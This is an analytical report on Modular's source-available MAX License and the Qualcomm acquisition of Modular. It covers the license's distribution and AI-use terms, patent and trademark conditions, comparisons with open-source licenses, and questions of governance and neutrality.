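The main grant is perpetual, worldwide and royalty-free. Anyone may copy MAX, modify it and distribute the modified version as object code. They may choose the license for their own additions, but the MAX parts stay under the MAX License, and they must give recipients a copy of its text.

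The license also lets developers distribute applications that contain MAX. They may again distribute MAX only as object code, and the application must have "material additional functionality". A company can sell a translation program that includes MAX, but probably not a program that only installs MAX.

Read literally, the two grants let people distribute a modified MAX without adding much to it, or an unmodified MAX inside an application, but neither clearly covers an unmodified copy on its own. A university that wants to offer its students the standard package should probably send them to Modular's download page.

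The limit on sharing source affects private business as well as public repositories. If a consultancy improves the graph compiler for a bank, it may deliver the compiled result, but the license does not clearly allow it to share the modified source, which the bank would need to maintain the work. The consultants might avoid this problem by making the changes on the bank's behalf, in the bank's own copy.

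The exception for contributions applies to forks (copies) of Modular's official repository, but Modular does not specify how long a fork may stay online if Modular rejects the contribution. This could matter soon because Modular is accepting only bug fixes at first, so a developer with a new kind of fusion may have to wait.

### The conditions

Distributors must keep Modular's notices and must not suggest that Modular has approved their version. They must also report in writing any violation they know of or suspect, and make a reasonable effort to enforce the terms of their own product. A small developer who bundles MAX therefore takes on some responsibility for what customers do with it.

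The license has no general ban on competing products. A company may sell an inference engine derived from MAX that competes directly with Modular's, as long as it distributes only object code. The license also doesn't require modified versions to pass a compatibility test, although Modular defends the license partly as a protection against incompatible versions.

The AI clause comes closest to banning competition. It forbids people to use any portion of MAX as training data or input for an AI system "in order to produce software that reimplements or substitutes for MAX", even if the new software contains no literal copy of MAX. People may still use AI tools to read, analyze, explain and improve MAX, or to write software that runs on it or works with it.

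Copyright generally protects code but not the methods behind it, so an engineer can study how MAX plans memory and write a new program that uses the same method. But the license forbids her from giving the source to an AI assistant to produce a substitute. This substantially limits what a team that writes most of its code with AI assistants can do with the source.

An engineer can clearly ask an assistant to explain a fusion rule, but not to translate the whole graph compiler into Rust. It is less clear whether an engineer who works on vLLM can ask for a version of one fusion rule, because Modular does not define how much of MAX a program must replace to count as a substitute. The clause does not limit anyone's rights to the Apache-licensed parts, so the same engineer could have an assistant translate every MAX kernel into CUDA.

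The Auditable Commercial License (2026), another source-available license, has a broader AI clause that forbids using code as training data, with an exception for ordinary use of AI tools. Whether Modular's clause applies depends on the purpose of the use, so it does not obviously stop an AI company from including the MAX repository in the training data for a general coding model.

The patent license is narrower than the copyright license. It lets people make, use, sell and import MAX "as delivered to You by Modular", which does not clearly include modified versions. Only Modular grants it. Several other clauses mention Modular's affiliates, but this one does not, so users cannot assume that it covers patents held by Qualcomm. Anyone who sues, claiming that MAX infringes a patent, loses the patent license on the day they file.

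The license grants no rights to Modular's trademarks except the mark for hosted services. In a general trademark policy from November 2024 that is still on its website, Modular forbids standalone domain names containing "MAX" and asks for a trademark notice in documentation and marketing. But that policy is addressed to licensees under the old MAX and Mojo license, so it is unclear how far it binds people who use MAX under the new one.

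Modular may collect data about how people use MAX and use or share that data for any purpose. The license does not forbid users from removing the code that collects it. Modular provides no warranty and limits its liability to $100. Users must defend Modular if a third party alleges that their application or modified version of MAX infringes the third party's rights. As written, this applies even if the allegation concerns code that Modular wrote.

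A material breach of any provision ends the user's rights, with no grace period to fix it. Modular does not explain what would then happen to customers who already have the user's product.

Modular can change the license terms, but only for versions released on or after the date of the change. A company that dislikes the new terms can stay on version 26.7 under the current license. It would have to fix any new security problems itself, and it could not freely share the source of those fixes with other companies that stayed on 26.7.

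People with a Modular account have also accepted Modular's *Terms of Use* (2026), last changed on 17 August. These forbid using the Modular Platform to develop a competing product. The Terms define the platform as Modular's hosted service, so this rule probably does not restrict a downloaded copy of MAX. A separate rule against reverse engineering with AI covers Modular's intellectual property in general, and its definition of AI-derived work includes software for which Modular's code was merely an "inspiration". This rule is much stricter than the AI clause in the MAX License. The older Community License was part of the Terms of Use, but the MAX License does not mention them, which suggests that the new license stands alone. A company that plans to use AI heavily on the MAX source should ask Modular to confirm this.

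### How the terms changed

| Date | Main terms |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2024 | Supported hardware only, no reverse engineering, limits on competing uses |
| 23 April 2025 | Free for research and other use outside commercial production. In commercial production, free on CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs and on up to eight other accelerators |
| 20 March 2026 | Same device limits, "Powered by Modular" notice, no reverse engineering, permission needed for custom hardware |
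| 18 August 2026 | Device restrictions dropped, source access promised |
| 21 October 2026 | No device limits, source available, distribution mainly as object code, mark required only for hosted services |

The ScanCode license database classifies the first of these, Modular's *MAX & Mojo Community License* (2024), as "Proprietary Free", meaning it cost nothing but was not open source. Modular's *A New, Simpler License for MAX and Mojo* (2025) admits that users had found the license restrictive and confusing and introduces the device tiers as a simplification.

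That announcement asked companies that used MAX commercially on CPUs or NVIDIA GPUs to share their logo and a short story. The March 2026 text (Modular, 2026) went further and required companies to report commercial production use within 30 days, let Modular use their name and logo in its marketing, and display "Powered by Modular" on every product that included the software. The MAX License contains none of these duties, only the narrower one for hosted services.

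### A firm with 500 AMD GPUs

A firm that runs its own product on 500 AMD GPUs could not have done so under the 2024 license, which allowed only supported hardware. As late as April 2025, Modular supported only NVIDIA accelerators.

Under the tiers, the firm could have used any number of NVIDIA GPUs but only eight from AMD, and it would have needed a separate agreement for the other 492. The limit applied to the firm, its affiliates and its partners combined, so the firm could not have avoided it by dividing the GPUs among subsidiaries. In *MojoLang and MAX Open Source & Licensing Clarification*, qdaicho asked whether the software would stop working after the eighth device or the limit was purely legal. Modular answered that it was working through the feedback. The license made customers responsible for counting their own devices.

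Since August the number of GPUs has not mattered. The firm may also modify MAX for its own use without showing anyone the changes. Whether it has to display Modular's mark depends on what it sells. It does not have to if it sells a photo editor to consumers. It probably doesn't have to if it sells companies an accounting program that uses MAX to summarize invoices, because the customers are buying accounting software rather than an inference service. But Modular does not define "inference service", and a product that gives companies fairly direct access to a model could count as one.

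### A cloud company that sells inference

The 2024 license restricted "Competitive Activity", a term users found hard to interpret. In *Exploring the legal limits of MAX*, one user asked whether an engineer would violate the license simply by deploying AI in the cloud for an employer. In *Is model building under the community license?*, rubn planned to release AI agents that other companies could host as part of their inference services, and was told in March 2025 that this was fine. The answer concerned one developer's agents, so a cloud company could not safely have treated it as general permission to sell inference.

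After the tiers arrived, a user in *How much does it cost to use Modlar products?* wrote that companies still could not offer inference interfaces built on MAX. The March 2026 license contains no such rule, so either Modular had removed it by then or the user was mistaken. Under that license, a cloud company could apparently sell inference on any number of NVIDIA GPUs, with the "Powered by Modular" notice.

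The MAX License lets a company use MAX on any hardware, without fees, to sell a model's output. Because customers receive only that output, the limits on distributing MAX hardly affect the company, and it can keep its improvements private. If it sells to other companies or organizations, however, it must use the "Modular Accelerated" mark or another mark that Modular chooses. It must download the mark from a Modular website, accept that site's terms, follow the brand guidelines, submit all materials that show the mark, and wait for written approval.

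This gives Modular more control than the old notice did. Modular can revise the guidelines at any time, and it can withhold or cancel approval if the materials do not comply. It has no deadline for answering a request. The license requires a company to use the mark but forbids using it without approval, so a company without approval could not meet both terms. Modular also sells hosted inference, so a competitor would be wise to get approval before it signs up customers.

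### A chipmaker that ships its own version

The earlier licenses gave a chipmaker almost no way to sell a modified MAX for its own accelerator. The March 2026 version prohibited changes to the components that developers could redistribute. To run an application on custom hardware, a company had to ask Modular in writing, and Modular could refuse for any reason.

A chipmaker can now write a backend, build it into MAX and ship the result to customers as object code without asking Modular's permission or paying it. The chipmaker can charge for the product and set its own terms for the code it wrote. It must include the MAX License and must not present the product as Modular's.

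The chipmaker's freedom to publish source varies by part. It can open-source new kernels based on Modular's library and changes that let the Mojo compiler produce instructions for the chip. If the device interface is derived from Modular's backends, the chipmaker can publish its source only in a fork made for contributing to Modular. If its engineers write the interface independently and it only connects to MAX, they may be free to publish it, but it is often hard to tell what counts as a derivative work. Customers who get only a compiled backend will depend on the chipmaker for fixes.

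The patent terms are a greater risk here than in the other cases. The chipmaker is shipping a modified version, which the patent license does not clearly cover, and it may compete with Qualcomm, whose patents the license does not mention. The chipmaker would also have to defend Modular if someone claimed that the modified version infringed a patent. A large chipmaker would probably want a separate written patent agreement before selling such a product.

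### A developer who bundles MAX in a Python package

A Python package can either include a copy of MAX or list it as a dependency, which the user's computer downloads separately. Synaptic724 raised this issue in *General Licensing Question* in May 2026. The developer wanted to release a Mojo-based package under the AGPL, an open source license that requires people who distribute a program to provide its source, and also sell it under a commercial license.

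Modular replied that listing its software as a dependency was much simpler, because the developer then only had to make the dependency and its license clear. A package that included parts of the kit needed material functionality of its own, terms consistent with Modular's, and all the required notices. The developer could not offer those parts as a standalone library or license them under the AGPL. Businesses that used the package in a commercial product also had to display "Powered by Modular".

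This problem ended for Mojo when Modular made the language open source, but the distinction between depending on MAX and bundling a copy of it still matters. The developer may include compiled MAX components in a package that does something substantial, and may choose the license terms for the rest of the package. A package that only renames MAX's functions would probably not qualify. Businesses that use the package no longer have to display a notice unless they offer a hosted service of the kind described above.

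The AGPL is still a problem for a bundled copy of MAX. If MAX and the developer's code form one program, the AGPL requires the developer to provide the source for all of it, but the MAX License does not let them pass on the source of the compiler or runtime. A developer who owns all the other code could add an exception to the AGPL for MAX, but one who has copied AGPL code from other projects would also need its authors' permission.

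The *Licensing* category of Modular's forum has a thread from 23 October, the day after the release, about how to comply with the license in a Python wheel, the standard format for ready-to-install Python packages.

### Comparison with the Open Source Definition

A license has to satisfy all ten criteria of the Open Source Definition. The MAX License fails at least six:

| Criterion | MAX License | Result |
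|---|---|---|
| Free redistribution | No royalties, but an unmodified copy apparently has to be part of a larger application | Fails |
| Source code | People may generally distribute only object code | Fails |
| Derived works | People may modify MAX but not distribute the modified source freely | Fails |
| Integrity of the author's source | A license may restrict modified source only if it lets people distribute patches, and this one has no general permission for them | Fails |
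| No discrimination against persons or groups | Some companies have extra duties, but nobody is excluded | Probably meets |
| No discrimination against fields of endeavor | Nobody may use MAX as AI input for building a substitute | Fails |
| Same rights for every recipient, without a further license | Recipients get the same terms, but hosted services must accept separate brand terms | Doubtful |
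| Not specific to a product | The right to publish source depends on a fork of Modular's repository | Fails |
| No restrictions on other software | Developers choose the terms for their own code | Meets |
| Technology-neutral | The AI clause singles out one technology | Doubtful |

Most of the failures come from the limits on sharing source code. Even without those limits, the AI clause would keep the license from being open source, and the mark for hosted services might too.

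### Comparison with Apache 2.0 and the Business Source License

Software companies often use the Business Source License to publish code without letting competitors sell it. The license lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute the source, but production use requires the owner's permission, which the owner can grant for only some purposes. Each version becomes open source within four years of its release.

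| | Apache 2.0 | MAX License | Business Source License 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial production use | Allowed | Allowed | Only as far as the owner permits |
| Publishing modified source | Allowed | Only in a fork for contributions | Allowed, under the same license |
| Selling a competing hosted service | Allowed | Allowed, with Modular's mark | Usually forbidden |
| Express patent license | Yes, from every contributor | Yes, from Modular, for MAX as delivered | No |
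| Using AI to write a substitute | No special rule | Forbidden | No special rule |
| Later change to open source | Already open source | None promised | After four years at most |

Apache 2.0 also puts fewer duties on distributors. They have to include the license, keep the notices and mark the files they changed, but they do not have to report violations. They owe other contributors an indemnity only if they choose to offer their own customers a warranty or similar commitment. Apache's patent license covers each contribution both alone and combined with the software the contributor submitted it to, whereas Modular's covers only the version that Modular delivers.

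The LLVM exceptions, which Modular added to the Apache 2.0 license for Mojo and the kernels, mainly free developers from including the license and notices when the compiler puts pieces of Modular's code into their programs. FOSS Force says the exceptions mean that compiled Mojo programs do not have to be released under an open source license, but Apache 2.0 already allows that. Modular calls Apache 2.0 the "gold standard" for languages and compilers because of its flexibility, but it did not choose that license for MAX's graph compiler.

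The MAX License and the Business Source License restrict nearly opposite things. A company that only wants to run MAX in production is better off under the MAX License because it needs no permission. Chipmakers that wanted to develop MAX together, without Modular, would be better off under the Business Source License because they could exchange modified source and would eventually have an open source version. If Modular had published release 26.7 under the Business Source License, the release would become open source by October 2030. Under the MAX License, its graph compiler, runtime and backends will stay source available unless Modular relicenses them.

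## Who controls MAX and how outsiders can take part

Modular owns the MAX code, so only Modular can relicense it. Qualcomm owns Modular, so a company that sells AI chips controls software that should run well on its competitors' chips. Outsiders can build the code and send in bug fixes. Modular also plans an alliance program that would give hardware makers and other companies some influence over the platform's direction.

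### The purchase

Qualcomm, best known for the Snapdragon processors in phones, wants to sell more chips to data centers. It announced the agreement to buy Modular on 24 June 2026, the day of an investor event in New York. Qualcomm gave no price in its announcements, but according to SiliconANGLE's *Qualcomm shares jump 14% on Modular acquisition, guidance upgrade* (2026), it planned to pay with 19.2 million of its shares, worth $3.92 billion before the news moved their price. ABI Research notes that investors had valued Modular at about half that amount, $1.9 billion, in September 2025.

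Qualcomm (2026) gave two main reasons for buying Modular. It wanted a software layer that works with any maker's chips, so that customers can choose their hardware, and it wanted its own new AI chips to perform at their best from launch. In *Qualcomm acquires Modular to add open software chops* (2026), Constellation Research analyst Holger Mueller called the deal a move beyond hardware into infrastructure and platform software. NAND Research wrote that the deal supplied the software foundation Qualcomm's data-center plans had lacked.

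The purchase closed on 29 July. Lattner, until then Modular's chief executive, became Qualcomm's executive vice president for advanced AI software and platforms. Tim Davis, the other co-founder, now runs Modular as its general manager, according to a notice Modular posted on its forum. Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud, the company's hosted inference service, continue as separate products, and Qualcomm promised to invest more in them.

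Modular had decided to open-source Mojo before the deal, as both ABI Research and Peddie point out. It promised to publish the rest of MAX only in August, three weeks after the purchase closed and presumably with Qualcomm's approval.

### Why the owner matters to other chipmakers

A year before the sale, Lattner wrote in *How is Modular Democratizing AI Compute?* (2025) that Modular's aims included uniting hardware makers and an industry with competing interests. Modular sold no chips then, so a chipmaker that worked with it was not helping a direct rival.

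Suppose a startup is designing an accelerator to compete with Qualcomm's Dragonfly. To have MAX ready when the chip goes on sale, it would want Modular's engineers to study the chip's instructions, memory design and expected speed months in advance. Those engineers now work for a competitor. The startup could use the published source to do the port itself without revealing anything, but it would lose the engineers' help.

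Qualcomm can also influence how much work Modular does for each chip. A rival's chip could fall behind if nobody updated its hand-tuned kernels for the latest models, and it would be hard to tell whether the neglect was deliberate or due to a staff shortage.

In August, Modular pledged to continue supporting and optimizing for hardware that competes directly with Qualcomm's. The pledge includes no staffing commitments, deadlines or outside checks, and the MAX License does not require Modular to provide any updates.

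Qualcomm has a business reason to keep the pledge. Peddie points out that the company sells no data-center GPUs, so developers who depend on CUDA are unlikely to choose its chips. In August, a commenter on Hacker News asked whether Qualcomm was "commoditizing" its complement. A complement is something customers need to use a product, as chip buyers need software. If good software becomes cheap and works with every chip, buyers can compare chips by price, speed and power use. Peddie expects that comparison to favor Qualcomm, though he calls the benefit unproven.

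This incentive protects some chipmakers more than others. Few companies would adopt MAX if it ran badly on the NVIDIA GPUs they already own, so Qualcomm needs good NVIDIA support to attract users. But supporting a small startup's inference chip attracts few users and helps a competitor. The incentive could weaken if Qualcomm's own accelerators became popular, because Qualcomm would then gain less from making it easy to switch chips.

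Qualcomm's own products are creating more work for Modular. At Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit in September, Lattner presented plans to extend Modular's software from data-center accelerators to Snapdragon PCs and other devices, 안 reported.

### Building the code and contributing to it

Modular keeps Mojo and MAX in a public repository on GitHub and builds both with Bazel, a tool that works out which pieces of a program depend on which others and reuses finished pieces that have not changed. After downloading the repository, a developer can build the Mojo compiler and use it to run a small program with one command:

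`./bazelw run --config=build-mojo KGEN:mojo -- run hello.mojo`

The setting `build-mojo` makes Bazel compile everything from the local source, including the developer's changes. `KGEN:mojo` is the build target for the compiler, and Bazel passes anything after the two dashes to it. Developers who are not changing the compiler can save time with `prebuilt-mojo`, which downloads the latest test version instead. A similar command runs the standard library's tests, so contributors can check a change before they submit it.

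Modular has opened the code to contributions in stages. It has accepted changes to the Mojo standard library since 2024. When it published the Mojo compiler in August 2026, it was not yet accepting contributions to the compiler but aimed to start by the end of the year, according to FOSS Force's *Modular’s Got Its ‘Mojo’ Working Fully Open Source* (2026). Peddie reported that Modular wanted to be deliberate about accepting them because of AI-assisted coding. Modular opened the compiler to contributions on 17 September.

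Modular is starting by accepting bug fixes to the newly published parts of MAX. It plans to accept more over time but has given no dates. A developer can therefore submit a fix if the runtime releases a buffer too early. A chipmaker with a new backend apparently cannot contribute it yet, although it may sell the backend in compiled form.

| | Mojo compiler and standard library (open source) | MAX graph compiler, runtime and backends (source available) |
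|---|---|---|
| Who accepts changes | Modular | Modular |
| What outsiders can contribute | Library changes since 2024, compiler changes since September 2026 | Bug fixes since October 2026 |
| If Modular rejects a change | Anyone can publish a version that includes it | Developers can use it privately or distribute it as object code |
| If Modular stops development | Others can continue the project in public | Others can maintain private copies and distribute object code |

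Contributors to the source-available parts also give Modular more rights than they receive. Under the Modular license, changes shared with the company count as feedback, which Modular and its affiliates, including Qualcomm, may use without restriction or payment. If AMD submitted a fix to the memory allocator, Qualcomm could use it in any product, but AMD would still have only the MAX License's limited rights to the surrounding code.

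Outsiders can also take part without changing MAX itself. In October, Modular introduced a grant program that supports community projects.

### The planned alliance program

In August, Modular described the alliance as a program for hardware vendors, model providers, cloud companies and data-center operators. Members would have a direct role in integrating MAX and optimizing it for their platforms, and would help shape its future. In October, Modular said it planned to launch the program "in the next few months". The threads listed in the Modular category of the company's forum, which run to 11 November, include no launch announcement.

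Modular has not specified what alliance members will get that other companies lack. Anyone can already read the source, and a chipmaker can already write and sell its own backend. Membership would be more valuable if it included early notice of interface changes, a way to contribute whole backends, or a patent license that clearly covers modified versions and Qualcomm's patents, but Modular has promised none of these. Modular makes the decisions for now. It has not explained how the alliance will make decisions, and members could help shape the platform without having a vote.

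Modular has not named any members either, but several companies have worked with it or appeared at its events. HTEC ported MAX to Google's TPU, and Microsoft is helping bring Mojo to Windows. In the August announcement, Sid Sheth, the head of the chip startup d-Matrix, praised his company's partnership with Modular. The program for Modular's conference listed speakers from d-Matrix, Amazon's cloud division and Qualcomm on a panel about software for several kinds of chips, and AMD also appeared on stage.

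AMD's appearance is the most interesting because AMD competes with Qualcomm in PC and data-center processors. ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Modular Open-Sourced at ModCon 2026* (2026) called the appearance "a big step". But AMD has its own software, ROCm, and speaking at a conference is a much smaller commitment than assigning engineers to MAX or sharing plans for future chips. Amazon's interest is harder to interpret because Qualcomm announced a data-center collaboration with Amazon three weeks after the conference.

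Modular could have given control to an independent body. In August, Peddie asked why Qualcomm had not submitted the technology to Khronos, an industry consortium that maintains standards such as OpenCL, a programming interface for different kinds of processors. NAND Research's *Modular ModCon 2026* (2026) compares Modular with the UXL Foundation, a group including Intel and Google that develops the oneAPI specification for programming accelerators. It concludes that Modular can move faster than a consortium but depends on Qualcomm's continued investment and neutrality.

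Lattner would probably object to a consortium on technical grounds. In an article for Modular on older AI compilers, he argues that OpenCL failed to deliver performance because it did not give programmers full access to the hardware. When it open-sourced Mojo, Modular also wrote that small teams design languages better than committees do.

Modular's website advertises the alliance as "LLVM, but for AI". Lattner started LLVM, which has a permissive license and a nonprofit foundation. One of Modular's leaders serves on the foundation's board. The source-available parts of MAX have neither a permissive license nor an independent foundation, so the comparison fits the present arrangement less well than it fits Modular's hope that many companies will share MAX.

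### Modular's case for restricting the source

Modular says it designed the MAX License partly to guard against fragmentation, in which a shared project splits into incompatible versions. It argues that this often happens to shared infrastructure and would be especially harmful to MAX, which exists to give different chips a common programming model.

The October announcement links to Lattner's history of MLIR, which Modular (2025) published that April, as evidence that open source projects face such problems. While Lattner was working on Google's TPUs, teams were building compilers for different hardware and reinventing the same ideas with small variations. Jeff Dean, then Lattner's manager, suggested a new compiler to unify them, and MLIR was the result. The duplication came before MLIR, so this part of the history mainly shows why the industry needed common infrastructure.

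MLIR's later use gives Modular's argument some support. Google's XLA, the kernel language Triton and MAX's graph compiler all use MLIR, but a developer cannot simply load a kernel package written for one into another. The toolkit itself has fragmented less. In November 2025, Modular wrote that the LLVM community was using MLIR to support many kinds of chips "without fragmenting their tools". Both can be true because companies can build incompatible products with the same toolkit.

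TVM, an open source compiler for AI models, is a closer parallel to MAX. It attracted hardware vendors because it was a working program rather than just a specification, but Lattner writes that conflicting commercial interests then fragmented it. He acknowledges that he was never directly involved in TVM.

LLVM's permissive license has not stopped competing companies from sharing it, and most hardware vendors rely on it to move computation to GPUs and other accelerators. However, Phoronix's *LLVM Looking To Better Collaborate Around Common AI/GPU/FPGA Offloading* reported that each vendor was basically creating its own runtime and often keeping the code in its own copy of LLVM. Modular's worry about MAX's runtime and backends is therefore reasonable. The LLVM developers who wanted to reduce this duplication proposed a common runtime within the project, not a stricter license.

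Modular is also right that incompatible versions would harm MAX. If an AMD version and a Qualcomm version required kernels to describe their data in different ways, a developer would have to maintain two sets of kernels, which is the work MAX is supposed to save. A separate version that kept the same interfaces would do much less damage and could help the owners of a chip that Modular neglected.

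It is doubtful that the MAX License can prevent MAX from splitting into incompatible versions. It lets a chipmaker change any interface and sell the result as object code without passing a compatibility test, so two chipmakers could sell versions that cannot run each other's kernels. Apache 2.0 would allow this too, but it would also let them publish their source, and anyone could then merge the two versions. The MAX License rules this out unless the changes go through a fork made for contributing to Modular.

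The license prevents other companies from developing a rival version of MAX in public. Modular could argue that this encourages everyone to bring improvements to one place, where its engineers can keep them compatible. The argument would be more persuasive if Modular accepted more than bug fixes. Modular could protect compatibility directly by publishing a set of tests and letting only versions that pass them use the MAX name. It could also require companies that distribute modified versions to publish their source, as the GPL does.

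Modular's choice of license for Mojo weakens its case further. An incompatible version of Mojo would also harm MAX, because MAX's kernels depend on the language. Yet Modular chose Apache 2.0 for the Mojo compiler because it wants people to use Mojo in as many applications as possible. It can still protect the official version by rejecting changes it dislikes. Commenters on Hacker News compared this approach to SQLite's. Anyone may copy and change that database, but its developers do not accept code from just anyone.

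Modular replies that fragmentation is a particular danger for "foundational infrastructure like MAX". But LLVM and Mojo are also foundational, and Modular does not explain in its announcement why MAX needs a stricter license than they do. Modular could point out that chipmakers have more reason to diverge in a runtime or a backend than in a general programming language. Experience with LLVM's runtimes supports this, but it does not show that restricting the source would make chipmakers converge again.

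Modular's second stated reason for the license is the long-term sustainability of MAX and its ecosystem, which explains some of the terms better than the first reason does. The mark for hosted services promotes Modular's brand, and the AI clause makes it harder for a competitor to produce a cheap substitute. Modular expects its approach to keep evolving, as it did with Mojo, so it may loosen the terms later.

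### Outside views on neutrality, lock-in and trust

Most of the published opinions date from June to August 2026, before anyone outside could read the MAX License or the newly published source.

Some developers distrusted the new owner. On the day Qualcomm announced the deal, Kausch wrote in *Open Source even after Qualcomm takeover?* that the company did not have a "pro open-source image" and pointed to immature Linux support for its laptop processors. Kausch hoped that Mojo and MAX would remain free for hobbyists and tiny startups, and expected the license's separate treatment of non-NVIDIA hardware to become awkward once MAX supported Qualcomm's chips. Modular replied that it still planned to open-source Mojo that year but could not answer the other questions yet. It did so in August and dropped the device limits the same day. Lattner was more optimistic, predicting "a new era in open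 software development" for Qualcomm in a statement reproduced in *Qualcomm Acquiring Modular* (2026).

By August, NAND Research considered Qualcomm's quick move toward openness a good sign, because many people had feared that Qualcomm would use Modular to build a closed system around its own chips. But it called dependence on one parent company Modular's weakest point, since other hardware makers had not had time to test Qualcomm's neutrality, and said Modular would have to operate independently enough to attract contributions from Qualcomm's competitors. NAND Research does business with many technology companies and discloses that these may include the ones it writes about.

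NAND Research also wrote that Qualcomm was giving up direct licensing control over technology it had just bought. This is largely true of Mojo, which anyone can now develop without Modular, but much less true of MAX, because the October license keeps public development of the compiler, runtime and backends under Modular's control.

Analysts doubted that releasing the code would be enough to end developers' dependence on CUDA. Peddie wrote in August that NVIDIA's real advantage was 15 years of libraries, tools and developer habits, and that the next 18 months of work on libraries would matter more than the release of the Mojo compiler. He thought the real test was whether Qualcomm would pay for that work. NAND Research added that Modular had little record of production use apart from showcase customers such as the AI company MiniMax.

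In August, several developers wrote on Hacker News that the closed Mojo compiler had kept them from trying the language, and one called this a "knock-out criterion" for many people. They were reacting to a release under the Apache 2.0 license, so their enthusiasm may not extend to MAX, whose source they can read but not freely republish.

The October release drew little reaction on Modular's own forum. In a November list of threads, the announcement that MAX was source available had 173 views and no replies, while the thread about Qualcomm's plan to buy Modular had 1,116 views and seven replies. The Qualcomm thread had been up four months longer, and developers also discuss MAX on Modular's Discord server, so these numbers are only weak evidence of low interest. Modular published answers to common questions about the license on the day of the release and scheduled a live session with Lattner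 and Davis for 10 November.
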